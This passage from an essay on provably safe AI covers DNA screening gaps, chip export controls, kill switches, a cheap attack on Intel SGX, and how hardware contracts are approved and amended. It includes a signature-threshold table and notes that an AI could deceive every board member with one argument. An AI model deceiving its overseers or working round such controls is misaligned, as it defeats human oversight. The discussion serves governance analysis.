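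A team led by Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in October 2025 that lists of forbidden sequences aren't enough. They used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. A list of approved sequences would have rejected all the redesigned toxins, but it would also have rejected any useful new protein that a biologist wanted to make.

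Controls on chips have met political as well as technical resistance. In May 2025 US senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips for export to include a way to verify their location. That August, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly rejected built-in kill switches, arguing that hackers could use them too, which would extend the denial-of-service problem to an entire industry.

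The 2023 proposal also requires physical attacks on secure hardware to be more expensive than they are. Tegmark and Omohundro cited Intel's Software Guard Extensions as an existing way to protect secrets on a chip. In October 2025 academic researchers defeated this protection on some servers by placing a device that cost less than $50 between the processor and its memory. Intel says the technology isn't meant to stop attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable for a company renting a guarded data center, but a provable contract has to work even when the machine's owner is the attacker.

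### Who writes and changes the contracts

Omohundro wrote that the proposed hardware could make even powerful systems obey "rules that humanity selects", but humanity has no settled procedure for selecting them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should ideally decide together how much risk to accept, and that a public specification would make this easier because outsiders could examine it. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions.

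A meta-contract can at least make the voting rules hard to break. Suppose a biosafety board has seven members, and a change to the approved list needs a certain number of their digital signatures. Each member has a 95% chance of being available on a given day, and a 10% chance of being bribed or deceived into signing a harmful change. If the members' chances are independent, the number of signatures required makes a large difference.

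| Rule | Chance that enough members are available | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 95% | 1 in 10 |
| Five of seven must sign | 99.6% | About 1 in 5,700 |
| All seven must sign | 70% | 1 in 10 million |

Requiring five of the seven signatures is safer and more reliable than relying on one official. Requiring all seven is safer still, but the board would often be unable to act, and a single lost key could stop it from approving anything. The figures are too optimistic if an AI finds one argument that deceives all the members, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

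The companies that the rules are supposed to restrict may also influence the people who write those rules. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety won't help if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. The kill switch they propose would let whoever issues its tokens shut down every AI system that depends on them. A government could use that power to stop a dangerous project, but also to shut down an opposition newspaper's computers.

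Omohundro hopes that provable contracts could make rivals more willing to cooperate. A discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* suggests that the contracts could impose joint limits on several parties. For example, two AI companies might both prefer to slow down, but each might fear that the other would secretly continue. If both installed the same contract, the contract could prevent their chips from exceeding a limit unless both companies approved. Ammann adds that a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had stayed within such a limit. These measures would help only if the contract covered all of both companies' chips.

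The same discussion proposes formalizing voting methods, including *quadratic voting*, in which the number of credits a person uses on an issue is the square of the number of votes they cast on it. Three votes take nine credits, so people can express a strong preference on one issue but have to give up influence on others. Secure hardware could count these votes correctly, but someone would still have to decide who receives credits and whether people in other countries get a say over chips that may affect them.

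People will also need to amend the contracts when they find mistakes or circumstances change. A meta-contract could require a 30-day wait before any amendment takes effect, so that outsiders have time to notice a harmful one. In an epidemic, that rule would delay the DNA sequences for a new vaccine by a month unless the contract includes an emergency procedure, which an attacker would then try to trigger by faking an emergency.
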